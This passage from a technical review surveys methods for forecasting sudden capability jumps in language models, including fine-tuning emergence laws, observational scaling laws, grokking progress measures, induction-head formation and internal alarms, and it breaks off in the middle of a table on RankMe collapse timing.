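Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters and used the models up to 1.5 billion to predict the performance of the largest. In one series, they predicted that the largest model would solve 5.987% of HumanEval, and it solved 5.990%. They made this prediction by fitting each problem separately, also using the loss on correct answers where successes were too rare. Fitting a single curve to the whole test gave 6.55%. In the other series, the problem-by-problem predictions were about 3% too high on HumanEval and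 19% too high on Emoji Movie, in which a model guesses a film from a string of emoji.

These forecasts extrapolate only a short distance. The largest model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the next one, and because training data grew with model size, it used about 2.6 times as much compute. Its success rate on Emoji Movie was still only 0.26%. The experiment shows that very low success rates can follow a predictable trend, but not that the trend continues through the large rise that would matter to users.

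PassUntil needs a known task, an automatic way to check answers and at least an occasional success. Guessing must also score close to zero. On questions with four options, guessing is right 25% of the time, which hides any small amount of real ability.

Hu and colleagues also found tasks that did not follow their law. They tested eight tasks in which a model must pick up an unusual pattern from examples in the prompt. On five, success grew faster with scale than a straight line would, which they call accelerated emergence. On the other three, the smallest models sometimes produced no correct answer in 100,000 attempts. They fitted curves to the five accelerating tasks afterwards but had not predicted the acceleration.

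Multi-step reasoning doesn't explain the acceleration. Hu and colleagues prove that if every step follows the scaling law, success on the whole task improves more slowly than the law at larger scales, because the hardest step increasingly holds it back. They suggest instead that a model may contain several circuits that can solve the same task, with the best one determining its success. Suppose one circuit has a success rate of exp(−6·N^(−0.1)) and another exp(−30·N^(−0.5)), where N is the number of parameters relative to the smallest model:

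| Relative size N | First circuit | Second circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | effectively 0 |
| 10 | 0.85% | 0.008% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 5.0% |
| 1,000 | 4.9% | 39% |

A forecaster with models up to N = 10 would measure the first circuit very accurately and predict a success rate of 4.9% at N = 1,000, but the model would succeed 39% of the time. More sampling wouldn't help much, because nearly all the correct answers from the small models would come from the first circuit. Hu and colleagues conclude that forecasting such cases accurately will require a better understanding of how models work.

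The evidence for this explanation is thin. The researchers fitted a two-circuit curve to each task and found that it matched better than the ordinary law, but it also has twice as many constants to adjust. Each task had only 20 test questions, and nobody looked inside the models for the circuits. The researchers call their own check of the hypothesis superficial. Still, the example shows how a forecast could fail even with nearly perfect measurements of behaviour.

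### Fine-tuning to bring the jump forward

A forecaster can also try to make a weak model show the skill early. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models that still performed at chance level when prompted with a few examples. Fine-tuned models began to improve at a higher loss, meaning earlier in training or at a smaller scale. With more fine-tuning examples, the improvement began even earlier.

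Snell and colleagues describe the jump with a line that is flat and then bends:

score = A·max(E − L, 0) + B

Here L is the model's loss in its original training, B is the score before the bend, A is the slope after it and E is the loss at which the score begins to rise. They then describe how the bend moves with the number D of fine-tuning examples:

E(D) = k·(log D)^α + C

with k, α and C as fitted constants. They call this an emergence law. To predict when a model will acquire the skill without fine-tuning, they fit the law to results from many values of D and extend it down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

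They tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They fitted the law only to checkpoints of the smallest model and compared its predictions with the bends in the larger ones. The tasks were MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical. On all four, the prediction was within 0.1 nats of the actual bend.

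Tests that left out later checkpoints showed that the lead time of a forecast depended on the task. On MMLU, the first model to show the skill had used 4.3 times as much compute as the strongest model required for a successful forecast. The ratio was 3.9 on GSM8K, 2.3 on CoLA and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA.

An error of 0.1 nats can mean an error in compute about as large as these lead times. If loss falls with compute at the typical exponent of 0.05, going from 2.0 to 1.9 nats takes about 2.8 times as much compute. Many of the errors were much smaller than 0.1 nats, but a forecast could be off by that much and still count as successful.

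The test was also retrospective. Snell and colleagues chose four tasks on which they already knew the larger models had improved, and compared alternative formulas on those same tasks. They included no tasks on which the larger models failed, so they couldn't estimate how often the method would raise a false alarm. The GSM8K forecasts were also somewhat unstable, succeeding, then failing, then succeeding again as the researchers removed checkpoints.

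Snell and colleagues made one forecast of a jump that no one had observed. Meta's LLaMA 2 models, which have up to 70 billion parameters, solve almost none of the problems in APPS, a difficult programming test. The largest solved 0.16%. By fine-tuning these models, they predicted that a LLaMA 2 model would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. They note that they cannot check this without a much larger model trained in the same way.

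Fine-tuning can work when an unaided model never succeeds, so it applies to more cases than repeated sampling. But the forecaster must know the task and have training examples for it, often several hundred, and the fine-tuned models must begin to show the skill. Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up the formation of a new ability or brings out one that is already there. They also expect that the method may work less well for tasks that combine many skills, such as acting as an autonomous agent. An internal warning sign would have to forecast jumps better than fine-tuning does to show that looking inside the model helps.

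### Forecasting from other models

A forecaster who has only a few models from one family may mistake a steep but smooth curve for a jump. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, fills the gaps between those models with models from other developers. It uses scores on eight standard benchmarks for 77 public models from 21 families. Because the scores rise and fall together, three combinations of them account for about 97% of the variation among models. The first, a kind of general ability, accounts for nearly 80%.

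Within a family, these combinations rise roughly in proportion to the logarithm of training compute. Families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability, but Ruan and colleagues assume that models with the same benchmark profile will perform similarly on a new task. They therefore predict the task score as

score = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

where z is a weighted sum of the three combinations plus a constant. The result is an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at first, then steep, then flat again near a perfect score.

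To test this, they fitted curves to weaker models and predicted the scores of stronger ones on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. Benchmark profiles gave much better predictions than training compute did. The table gives the typical error on the stronger models in percentage points, calculated as the square root of the mean squared error:

| Task | Prediction from compute | Prediction from benchmark profile |
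|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 | 6 |
| Answering questions in Persian | 14 | 6 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 | 11 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 | 10 |

Ruan and colleagues also registered their formulas in May 2024 and later checked them on 20 models, including some released after that date, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The predictions held up well. This is better evidence than a purely retrospective test, because they couldn't have adjusted the formulas to fit models that didn't exist yet. But other models had already made the jump on these tasks, so the formulas forecast how new models would do on a known curve, not that a new capability would appear.

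The method needs a varied group of models, including some that already perform slightly better than chance on the task. If every model is on the flat part of the S-curve, many curves fit the data equally well. The method also assumes that the new task draws on the same few abilities as the existing benchmarks. Ruan and colleagues used it successfully on two tests of models as agents, predicting GPT-4's performance from weaker models. But a capability that depends on something the benchmarks don't measure could depart from the curve without warning.

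Other researchers have tried choosing small tasks that predict success on a harder one. A study of such proxy tasks, described in the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), found that emergent abilities were harder to predict than other abilities, but not completely unpredictable.

### Learning from past training runs

All these methods require someone to choose a formula. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* instead trains a network, NeuNeu, to learn from past examples how scores develop. The examples are 9,504 accuracy curves, from 66 tasks in each of 144 language-model training runs covering six model sizes and 24 training datasets. NeuNeu predicts a new run's task scores over the last 80% of training from the scores over the first 20% and the probabilities that the model assigns to individual tokens of ordinary text.

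NeuNeu's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve fitted to each task, even though the researchers gave the curve the true future loss. NeuNeu also predicted runs of up to 12 billion parameters after learning only from models of up to 1 billion, and it worked on an architecture that is not a pure transformer. When the researchers withheld 13 tasks from its training, it still predicted them better than S-curves fitted directly to those tasks.

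About 90% of the improvement over the S-curves came from learning how accuracy develops over a run, and the other 10% came from the token probabilities. This suggests that past accuracy curves contain useful patterns that a simple formula doesn't capture. NeuNeu also gives a range for each forecast, and the ranges meant to contain 80% of the later scores contained 77.6%.

However, the average error barely reflects rare jumps. If one of the 66 tasks jumps by 40 points halfway through the forecast period and the forecast misses it completely, the average error rises by only 0.3 points. NeuNeu might recognise a flat curve that is about to rise if it was trained on many similar ones, but it has less evidence to use if a jump is unlike those in past runs.

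NeuNeu doesn't need training examples for the task or a model that already does better than chance, but someone must have a test for the task and run it early in training. Its reported results cover classification tasks, where a model chooses from a set of answers, not tasks such as writing programs. It also forecasts later points in a training run that has already begun, which is easier than predicting what a larger model will do before anyone trains it.

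### What is left of the strongest claim

Results with fine-tuning are evidence that a break can be forecast without understanding its mechanism. Snell and colleagues used a smaller model that had shown little or no sign of the skill to predict where scores would start to rise, without knowing how any of the models worked. The test was retrospective, which may make the method look more reliable than it is, but luck is unlikely to explain all four successes.

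The counterexample covers a narrow range, because its longest forecast reached only about four times the compute of the models it was based on. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's programming performance from models with a thousandth of its compute, but on problems that the smaller models could already sometimes solve. None of the confirmed forecasts described here concerned a capability that no model had yet shown. Ruan and colleagues' registered predictions concerned capabilities that other models already had, and the APPS forecast remains untested.

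A narrower version of the claim is still plausible. Wei and colleagues point out that we probably don't know all the tasks language models can perform, so a forecaster may have no performance curve to extend. Even on a known task, small models may succeed by one method while a second, more powerful method develops, as in Hu and colleagues' two-circuit example. Understanding the mechanism could help in that case if the second circuit is detectable inside the network before it noticeably affects the model's answers.

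## Do changes inside a network come before changes in what it can do?

Looking inside a network can give early warning only if its internals change before its answers improve. Researchers have checked this order most closely in small networks whose final solutions they understand almost completely. In these networks, the weights move towards the solution long before accuracy rises. The evidence from language models is more mixed, and researchers have often recognised the early changes only after studying the fully trained network.

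### Hidden progress in learning sparse parity

The 500 subtasks that Michaud and colleagues used were sparse parity tasks, in which the answer depends on a few bits of a random string. If each bit is +1 or −1, the answer is the product of the k bits that matter, and the network has to learn which bits those are. A network that multiplies the wrong set of bits is right half the time, no better than guessing, even when only one bit in its set is wrong.

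Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained many kinds of network on sparse parity. In almost all of them, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell quickly. Training did not seem to be a random search for the right set of bits, because a random search would sometimes succeed near the start, and none of a million training runs did.

Even the first training steps contain information about which bits matter. Training changes each weight according to its gradient, which gives the direction and strength of the push on that weight. Barak and colleagues derive a formula for the gradient. For a single neuron that receives 51 bits and starts with every weight equal to 1, the average push is 0.056 on the relevant weights and 0.001 on the others if the answer depends on two bits. If the answer depends on four bits, the push is only 0.001 on the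 relevant weights and 0.00007 on the others.

Each step uses a random sample of examples, so chance also moves every weight. A steady push adds up in proportion to the number of steps, but random movements partly cancel and grow only with the square root of that number. Suppose the push on a relevant weight is 0.001 per step and the random movement is 0.01. After 25 steps, the push has moved the weight by 0.025, and chance has typically moved it by 0.05. After 10,000 steps, the push has moved it by 10 and chance by about 1. When Barak and colleagues plotted the weights, the relevant ones grew during the plateau, but the loss began to fall only once they were larger than all the others.

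An idealised network that they analysed shows why the error stays flat. It computes k sums, one for each bit it has to find, and multiplies them. If each sum has the right sign with probability q, independently of the others, the answer is right with probability

1/2 + (2q − 1)^k / 2

For a product of three bits, this gives:

| Each sum has the right sign | The answer is right |
|---|---|
| 55% | 50.05% |
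| 65% | 51.4% |
| 75% | 56% |
| 85% | 67% |
| 95% | 86% |

This resembles the ten-step task, in which steady improvement on each step looked like a jump in the whole-task score. The early progress affects the network's answers, but a tester would need about four million questions to distinguish 50.05% accuracy from guessing, and the progress is much easier to see in the weights.

Barak and colleagues also plotted the furthest distance that any single weight had moved from its starting value, which can be measured without knowing which bits matter. This measure showed progress during the plateau and behaved differently when they trained a network on noise. They chose it because of their theory of how networks learn parity, but they did not try to use it to predict when the error would fall. The plateau depends on the network's design, and some wide networks with a different activation function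 had none.

### The Fourier solution to remainder addition

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a one-layer transformer solves the remainder-addition task described earlier. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers from 0 to 112 and tested it on the rest. Its test accuracy jumped to nearly 100% after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. Researchers call it grokking when test accuracy jumps like this long after a model has memorised the training data.

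The finished network adds numbers by rotation, as if moving a hand around a clock with 113 positions. It works in three steps:

1. It converts a and b into the waves cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k is the frequency.
2. It combines them with trigonometric identities such as cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. It gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a+b−c)), which is highest when c is the correct remainder.

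A full turn of the clock returns to the starting position, so 100 + 50 ends at 37, the remainder when 150 is divided by 113.

The network that Nanda and colleagues studied uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Frequency 14 alone would barely separate the right answer, which scores 1, from the answer 8 places further on, which scores 0.998. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the other scores 1.4. Removing any one of the five from the network's output raised the loss considerably, and removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%.

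Nanda and colleagues built two measures from this knowledge. Restricted loss is the network's loss when they keep only the five frequencies and a constant in its output. It falls as the Fourier solution becomes able to give correct answers on its own. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when they delete only the five frequencies. Memorised answers are spread across many frequencies, so the deletion leaves them mostly intact. Excluded loss therefore rises as the network starts to rely on the Fourier solution, even for pairs it had memorised.

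| Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| 1,400–9,400 | low and flat | high and flat | starts to fall | rises |
| 9,400–14,000 | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

The Fourier solution forms during the second period, while the training and test losses stay nearly flat. In the third period, weight decay removes the memorised solution, which needs larger weights, and the test loss drops. The internal changes therefore begin about 8,000 epochs before that drop.

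### Why the grokking measures came too late to warn anyone

Nanda and colleagues needed to know the five frequencies to calculate restricted and excluded loss, and they found those frequencies by analysing the finished network. Someone watching the run at epoch 5,000 would therefore not have had these measures. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers typically derive progress measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints.

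Two other measures in the same experiment needed less hindsight. The first is how strongly the network's weights concentrate on a few frequencies. An observer would have to suspect a Fourier solution to choose this measure, but wouldn't need to know which frequencies the network uses. It rose sharply only in the third period, when the test loss was already dropping. The second, the sum of the squared weights, requires no knowledge of the solution and fell throughout the second period. But weight decay always pushes weights toward zero, so a fall is poor evidence that the network is about to acquire a skill.

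Even with the right measures, Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come, because they had no way of knowing how far restricted loss must fall first. Someone who has analysed one run could look for the same solution in the next, which would help them anticipate a repeat of a known jump.

Understanding grokking has led to successful predictions of another kind. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a 2023 study by Varma and colleagues, who explained grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient general one. From this they predicted two new effects and then observed both. In ungrokking, a network that has learned the general solution goes back to memorising when researchers continue training it on too little data. In semi-grokking, the delayed jump reaches only partial accuracy. No earlier performance curve had shown either effect, but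 the predictions were for small networks that researchers already understood well.

### Induction heads and the bump in the loss

An attention head is a part of a transformer that moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied a circuit in which two heads together continue a repeated pattern. Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later another "Mrs", and treat each word as one token. The first head, called a previous-token head, adds to each position information about the token before it, so the position of "Dursley" records that "Mrs" came before. When the model reaches the second "Mrs", a head in a later layer, called an induction head, searches for a position that followed an earlier "Mrs", finds "Dursley" and makes it more likely to be predicted next. The circuit also works on random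 tokens, so it doesn't depend on memorised phrases.

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. To measure how well a model learned from its context, they compared its loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, the advantage at the later token rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same period.

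The change was large enough to make a visible bump in the loss curve, where the loss briefly fell faster than before or after. Most new skills affect too few tokens to do this, but this one affected many because text often repeats itself. In a passage from *Harry Potter*, the models became better at predicting the end of "The Dursleys", which had appeared before. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

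Several experiments suggest that induction heads cause the improvement. One-layer models can't form the ordinary circuit, and they never improved much. Olsson and colleagues then changed the architecture so that each head could use the preceding token when choosing where to attend, which made a separate previous-token head unnecessary. As they had predicted, one-layer models now improved, and larger models improved earlier than before. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of their learning from context.

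Their evidence for large models was only correlational, but later work has run causal tests on somewhat larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance on artificial sequences when researchers removed their induction heads. A model with 3 billion parameters also did much worse without them but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

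None of this shows that the circuit gives early warning. The heads and the skill appeared in the same period, and for the large models Olsson and colleagues had only 15 checkpoints, too few to tell which came first. The bump was also visible in the loss curve, without looking inside the network. Knowing the circuit was more useful for predicting how a new architecture would move the break. The performance curves of ordinary one-layer models did not indicate that a small change to their attention heads would let them learn from context.

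A theory of how the circuit forms could also help predict when it forms. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, analysed a modified transformer on a very simple task. They found that movement in only three directions among its weights accounts for the emergence of an induction head. They also found that the time this takes grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context would make it take about four times as long. This rule describes a simplified network and would need separate testing before anyone used it to forecast an ordinary language model.

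### Distinctions the output layer cannot yet express

A language model can also represent a distinction internally before it can use it in its answers. Its output layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score. If h is the model's last hidden state, meaning its activations just before the output layer, and w_v is the set of output weights for token v, the score is h·w_v. The choice between "are" and "is" therefore depends on

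h·(w_are − w_is)

Suppose the hidden state h consists of two numbers, and the second is +1 after a plural subject and −1 after a singular one. If w_are − w_is is (1, 0), the second number doesn't affect which verb the model chooses, but a linear probe trained on labelled examples would use it to identify plural subjects perfectly. If training later changes w_are − w_is to (0, 1), the model will start choosing the right verb even though its hidden states haven't changed.

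In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) found a gap between what the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model represented internally and what it could do. They gave the model phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet" and compared its scores for the singular and plural verb. By training step 512 of 143,000, a probe on the model's hidden states could tell almost perfectly whether the subject was singular or plural, even for nouns left out of the probe's training, but the model's own choice of verb was still at chance. Probes that used only the words of the prompt, or random numbers, also stayed near chance, so the information came from how the hidden states represented the words.

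The probe succeeds because it is trained on the correct labels to find whichever direction best separates them. The model produces its answer using only its current output weights, so information that a probe can read may not affect the answer until much later, if ever. Even an untrained network can pass on enough of its input for some probes to work, which is why He and colleagues also tested probes at step 0. A warning based on a probe alone could therefore be a false alarm.

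He and colleagues also showed that the output layer affects when a skill becomes visible. They trained three models with 31 million parameters from the same starting weights and changed only how fast the output layer learned. They then compared how well a probe and the model could do a simple task, identifying whether the next token was common or rare. The model caught up with the probe by step 2,048 in the run with the slowest output layer, and by step 1,024 in the other two. The final losses differed by no more than 0.06 nats. They trained each model only once, so the exact times are uncertain, but the result suggests that a jump in behaviour can partly reflect how quickly the output layer learns.

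This lag shows an internal change coming before a behavioural one, but its value as a warning is limited. It is largest in the first 1% or so of training, long before a language model is likely to have dangerous capabilities. A probe on the last hidden state is also much like a newly trained output layer, so brief fine-tuning, the behavioural method that Snell and colleagues used, might reveal the same distinction just as early, even though the model's unaided answers don't.

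### Circuits that change after they form

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) examined ten checkpoints from each of three language models that use about a billion parameters per token: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which has about 7 billion parameters in total. Xu gave the models artificial sequences with a repeated pair of tokens and counted a head as an induction head if it paid at least 50 times as much attention to the right position as to others. At least three such heads had appeared by 6 billion tokens of training in Pythia, by 23 billion in OLMo, and by OLMoE's earliest public checkpoint, at 20 billion.

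An induction head normally depends on a previous-token head, so previous-token heads might be expected to form first, but Xu's data don't show whether they do. Pythia and OLMoE first had 30 previous-token heads at the same checkpoint as their first three induction heads, and OLMo had 30 only much later than its first three induction heads. But one circuit needs far fewer than 30, and the first few could have formed between checkpoints.

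Xu also tracked the effective dimension of each head's output, which rose before the induction pattern did. In Pythia's strongest induction head, it jumped from about 3 to 27 by 0.54 billion tokens, while the attention pattern passed the threshold somewhere between 1.07 and 6.3 billion. Both measures are internal, so this doesn't show that either changed before behaviour did. Xu selected the heads from the finished models, and effective dimension also rises in heads that specialise in other things.

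Some abrupt internal changes don't signal a new skill. Many attention heads become attention sinks, which attend mostly to the first token of a text, whatever the text contains. In OLMo, the share of heads doing this jumped from 7% to 70% between two neighbouring checkpoints. The share rose gradually in OLMoE, which was trained on the same kind of data. An alarm triggered by any sudden change in attention would have gone off in OLMo at that jump, more than 200 billion tokens of training after the induction heads had formed.

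The heads in a circuit can also change while the model keeps the skill. Xu compared the heads that passed the induction test when the circuit first formed with those that passed at the end of training. Only about a third of the heads that passed at either time passed at both. OLMoE's two strongest early induction heads had almost completely lost the pattern by the end, though their attention to the right position had once been more than 150 times their attention to others. Tracking only the heads that passed at the end would have missed these two.

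## Can an internal signal serve as a forecast, and must it be understood to do so?

In the preprint *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) used an internal signal to forecast when transformers would learn induction, the skill of continuing repeated patterns, and counted the errors and false alarms. The signal was mechanistic, based on what researchers already knew about the induction circuit. Other researchers have tried unexplained internal statistics.

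### Timing induction by its precursor

Because induction heads normally depend on a previous-token head, Howe asked whether the step at which that head forms predicts when the model learns to copy. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, with identical settings but different seeds. In this language, each token makes some next tokens more likely than others. Passages repeat at varying distances, so a model can't copy by looking back a fixed number of places.

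The alarm went off when a head in the first layer reached a score of 0.10 for attention to the previous token. Howe counted a model as having learned to copy once repetition improved its predictions of random tokens by at least 2 nats in two tests in a row. This happened between steps 5,650 and 7,400, depending on the seed, and the alarm came a median of 975 steps earlier. The runs learned to copy in nearly the same order as their alarms went off (rank correlation 0.977).

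A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well. Howe tried a range of loss thresholds after seeing the results, and the best, 2.077 nats, also had a rank correlation of 0.977. But its median lead was only 50 steps, and in the worst case the loss crossed the threshold 25 steps after the event, so the rule was detecting the jump as it happened. Howe had chosen rank correlation as the measure of success before the experiment, and by that measure the internal signal only tied with the loss. In the preprint, Howe reports this as a failed prediction and argues that every forecast should be scored on lead time as well as ranking.

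A stronger behavioural measure might have done better than this one. The comparison focused on ranking, so it doesn't show how much advance warning a somewhat less accurate loss threshold would have given. Howe also didn't try fine-tuning, which brought jumps forward in Snell and colleagues' experiments. One closer alternative, the slight improvement in copying that precedes the jump, did fail, with a rank correlation of −0.03 with the jump's timing.

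All 30 runs had the same settings, so someone who had seen a few of them could have predicted step 6,500 every time and been off by at most 900 steps. Howe's alarm reduced the margin to 150 steps either way. Howe set this margin from the errors on 15 of the runs, so that it should cover about 90% of new runs, and it covered all of the other 15.

To measure false alarms, a forecaster also needs negative runs, in which the capability never appears. Howe made 15. Ten used the same language without the repetition, so induction wouldn't have helped, and five used one-layer models, which can't form the ordinary circuit. The alarm didn't go off in any of them. This surprised Howe, who had expected previous-token heads to form even without repetition. They didn't form because in this language the current token contains all the information needed to predict the next one, so attending to the token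 before it helps only when passages repeat.

Howe then fixed the rule, recorded it publicly and tested it in new settings. The rule forecast that a model would learn to copy between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm. It was right in all 10 runs with a wider model and less repetition, and in 9 out of 10 with a different artificial language of the same kind. Each test also included three negative runs, none of which set off the alarm.

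### A language in which the precursor misleads

Howe next tried to make the rule fail. In a new language, the next token depended partly on the token before the current one, so a previous-token head was useful even when nothing repeated. Howe predicted that the head would form even in models that couldn't learn induction. It did, and the alarm went off in all 10 negative runs, at steps between 650 and 4,400.

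Howe had also specified a repaired alarm in advance. It required the previous-token score to cross its threshold and the model to show some early improvement in copying at the same checkpoint. This alarm never went off in the 10 negative runs. In the 10 runs that learned induction, the order of the alarms exactly matched the order in which the runs learned it, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

The repaired alarm is no longer purely internal, since one of its two signals, the copying signal, comes from the model's outputs. The copying signal wasn't enough by itself either, because it produced two brief false alarms in ten runs in the new language and hadn't predicted the timing in the original one. For induction, the best alarm Howe found combines an internal signal with a behavioural one.

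Across all the experiments, the appropriate alarm never went off falsely in 33 negative runs. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9% by the usual 95% standard, since at that rate 33 independent runs would all be free of false alarms about 4% of the time. For the trap language alone, with only 10 negative runs, the upper limit is about 26%. All 33 runs also come from a few designs by the same person, so they can't show how often the alarm would go off for a reason nobody has thought of.

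### From a fixed delay to a proportion

The 975-step delay depended on the training settings. When Howe halved the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, the delay became 2.27 times as long. Halving the batch size, the amount of text in each step, made it 2.35 times as long. The fixed rule had passed its first two blind tests because the changes in those tests happened to leave the pace of learning about the same.

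Looking back over 80 runs, Howe found a more stable pattern. The alarm typically came 84.3% of the way from the start of training to the event, and in every run it came between 73.9% and 89.8% of the way. This gives a proportional rule:

step of the event ≈ 1.19 × step of the alarm

Howe then forecast that in new runs the event would come at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step at which the alarm occurred. In a blind test with a learning rate that none of the earlier runs had used, all five events fell within this range, at 1.16 to 1.23 times the alarm step.

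The new rule covers more settings but is much less precise. After an alarm at step 5,500, it forecasts an event between steps 6,105 and 7,480. This range is 1,375 steps instead of 300, nearly as wide as the 1,750-step spread of events in the original 30 runs. Five successes with such a wide range are modest evidence, although the observed ratios were much closer together than the rule required. The 80 runs also mix two alarms, since Howe used the combined alarm for the trap language and the previous-token score for the rest.

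A constant ratio may provide little information about the circuit. If a lower learning rate slows all of early training by the same factor, the alarm and the event both come later by that factor and their ratio stays the same. Howe doesn't know why the ratio is about 84%, and suggests that different patterns in the text compete to influence the weights. Until someone explains the ratio, a forecaster with a new architecture or capability would have to measure it again on runs in which the capability had already appeared.

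All these runs tested a single capability, using tiny models and artificial text. The author recorded the predictions in a public code repository before the tests but did not register them with an outside body. The work ran on a single consumer graphics card, so other researchers could repeat it cheaply.

Public language models provide a limited check. In the Pythia models, at 1.07 billion tokens of training, the strongest previous-token head already scored 0.37, while repetition improved predictions by only 0.02 nats. By the next checkpoint Howe examined, the improvement was 9.7 nats. The previous-token head also appeared before the jump in two generations of OLMo models. Xu's counts had left this order uncertain, partly because Xu recorded when 30 such heads had formed, whereas Howe tracked the strongest one. These models can't be used to test the timing of the forecast, because the checkpoints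 are too far apart and the jump came at about the same point, roughly 2.1 billion tokens, in all five sets of Pythia checkpoints that Howe studied, possibly because they had the same batch size and context length.

### Predicting induction heads before training starts

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that these two settings largely determine when induction heads form. Their formula is

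U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

U is the number of training steps before induction heads begin to form, B is the number of text sequences in each step, and C is the number of tokens in each sequence. Doubling the batch size B cuts the number of steps by about 23%. But each step then uses twice as much text, so the heads form after 55% more tokens.

The formula was fitted to 35 models with 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and the predicted and observed points had a correlation of 0.986. Adding the number of parameters didn't improve the predictions. When fitted to four fifths of the models and tested on the rest, the formula explained between 77% and 93% of the variation.

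For Pythia's settings, with 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, the formula gives about 400 steps, or 0.8 billion tokens. This is a little before the jump that Howe saw, as expected, because the formula estimates when the heads' score starts to rise. It isn't an independent prediction, though, since the Pythia models were among the 35.

Longer contexts delayed the formation of induction heads in Muşat and colleagues' simplified network, but in these results from ordinary language-model training, they made the heads form in fewer steps. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that longer contexts put more text and more repetition into each step, and that this outweighs the difficulty of searching through more tokens. A theory of how a circuit forms can therefore get the direction of an effect wrong if it leaves out a feature of real training.

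Settings alone don't determine whether the heads form at all. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 models on text with controlled amounts of repetition and measured two things. Frequency is the share of tokens that have appeared before in the same passage. Reliability is how often such a token is followed by the same token as before. If "Mrs" appears three times and "Dursley" follows it each time, reliability is high. Induction heads formed only when the two were high enough together, with a boundary at roughly

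reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

This requires a reliability of about 37% at a frequency of 10%, and about 20% at a frequency of 50%. Near the boundary, other features of the text also mattered, such as whether a few words were much more common than the rest.

A forecaster needs both formulas. With 16 sequences of 8 tokens per step, the first formula predicts that induction heads will form after about 57,000 steps. None formed in a run of nearly eight million steps, because such short passages contain too little repetition. Aoyama and colleagues fitted the first formula only to settings in which heads formed, so it can't be used to predict whether they will form in a new setting.

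These forecasts need no access to the network's weights or activations, and a developer can make them before training starts, which gives a much longer lead than Howe's 975 steps. Howe's alarm captures only the variation that remains between seeds. This variation was small in the six settings that Aoyama and colleagues repeated with three seeds, with a standard deviation of about 2% to 16% of the number of steps.

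The researchers did, however, use knowledge of the mechanism. They studied repeated pairs of tokens because they knew that induction heads copy them, and they detected the heads by their characteristic attention pattern. Someone who knew only that the loss curve has a bump would have had little reason to count these pairs. Understanding the circuit helped the researchers choose what to measure in the data, and they could then make the forecast without looking inside the network.

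### A collapse that comes before every hard task

Researchers rarely have this much knowledge of a circuit, so a statistic that worked without it would be valuable. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, tested several such statistics, mainly one called RankMe, which measures the effective dimension of a model's activations. The calculation starts with the final-layer activations for 200 examples of a task. A standard decomposition finds the independent directions in which they vary and gives each direction a singular value, σᵢ, for how strongly it contributes. RankMe converts these into shares and measures how evenly they are spread:

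pᵢ = σᵢ / Σⱼ σⱼ

RankMe = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

RankMe is 10 when ten directions have equal shares, and about 1.4 when two directions have shares of 90% and 10%.

Billa trained transformers of six sizes, from 405,000 to 151 million parameters, on eight tasks such as copying, sorting and multiplication. Each task had three levels of difficulty, which makes 144 combinations of task, level and model size. A model counted as having learned a task once its accuracy stayed at 50% or more for three checkpoints in a row.

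RankMe fell sharply between about steps 200 and 1,000 in every model and for every task, then partly recovered. Billa classed addition, multiplication and finding remainders as hard. For tasks of medium difficulty, RankMe always reached its lowest point before the model learned the task, including in repeat runs with different seeds. For easy tasks, the collapse often gave no warning because models learned them while it was happening.

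The trouble is that the collapse happens at about the same time for tasks that models learn at very different times. The table shows when the model with 85 million parameters learned five of them:

| Task | Step at which the model learned it |
|---|---|
| Comparing two-digit numbers | 200 |
| Copying five tokens | 500 |
| Adding two-digit numbers | 3,500 |
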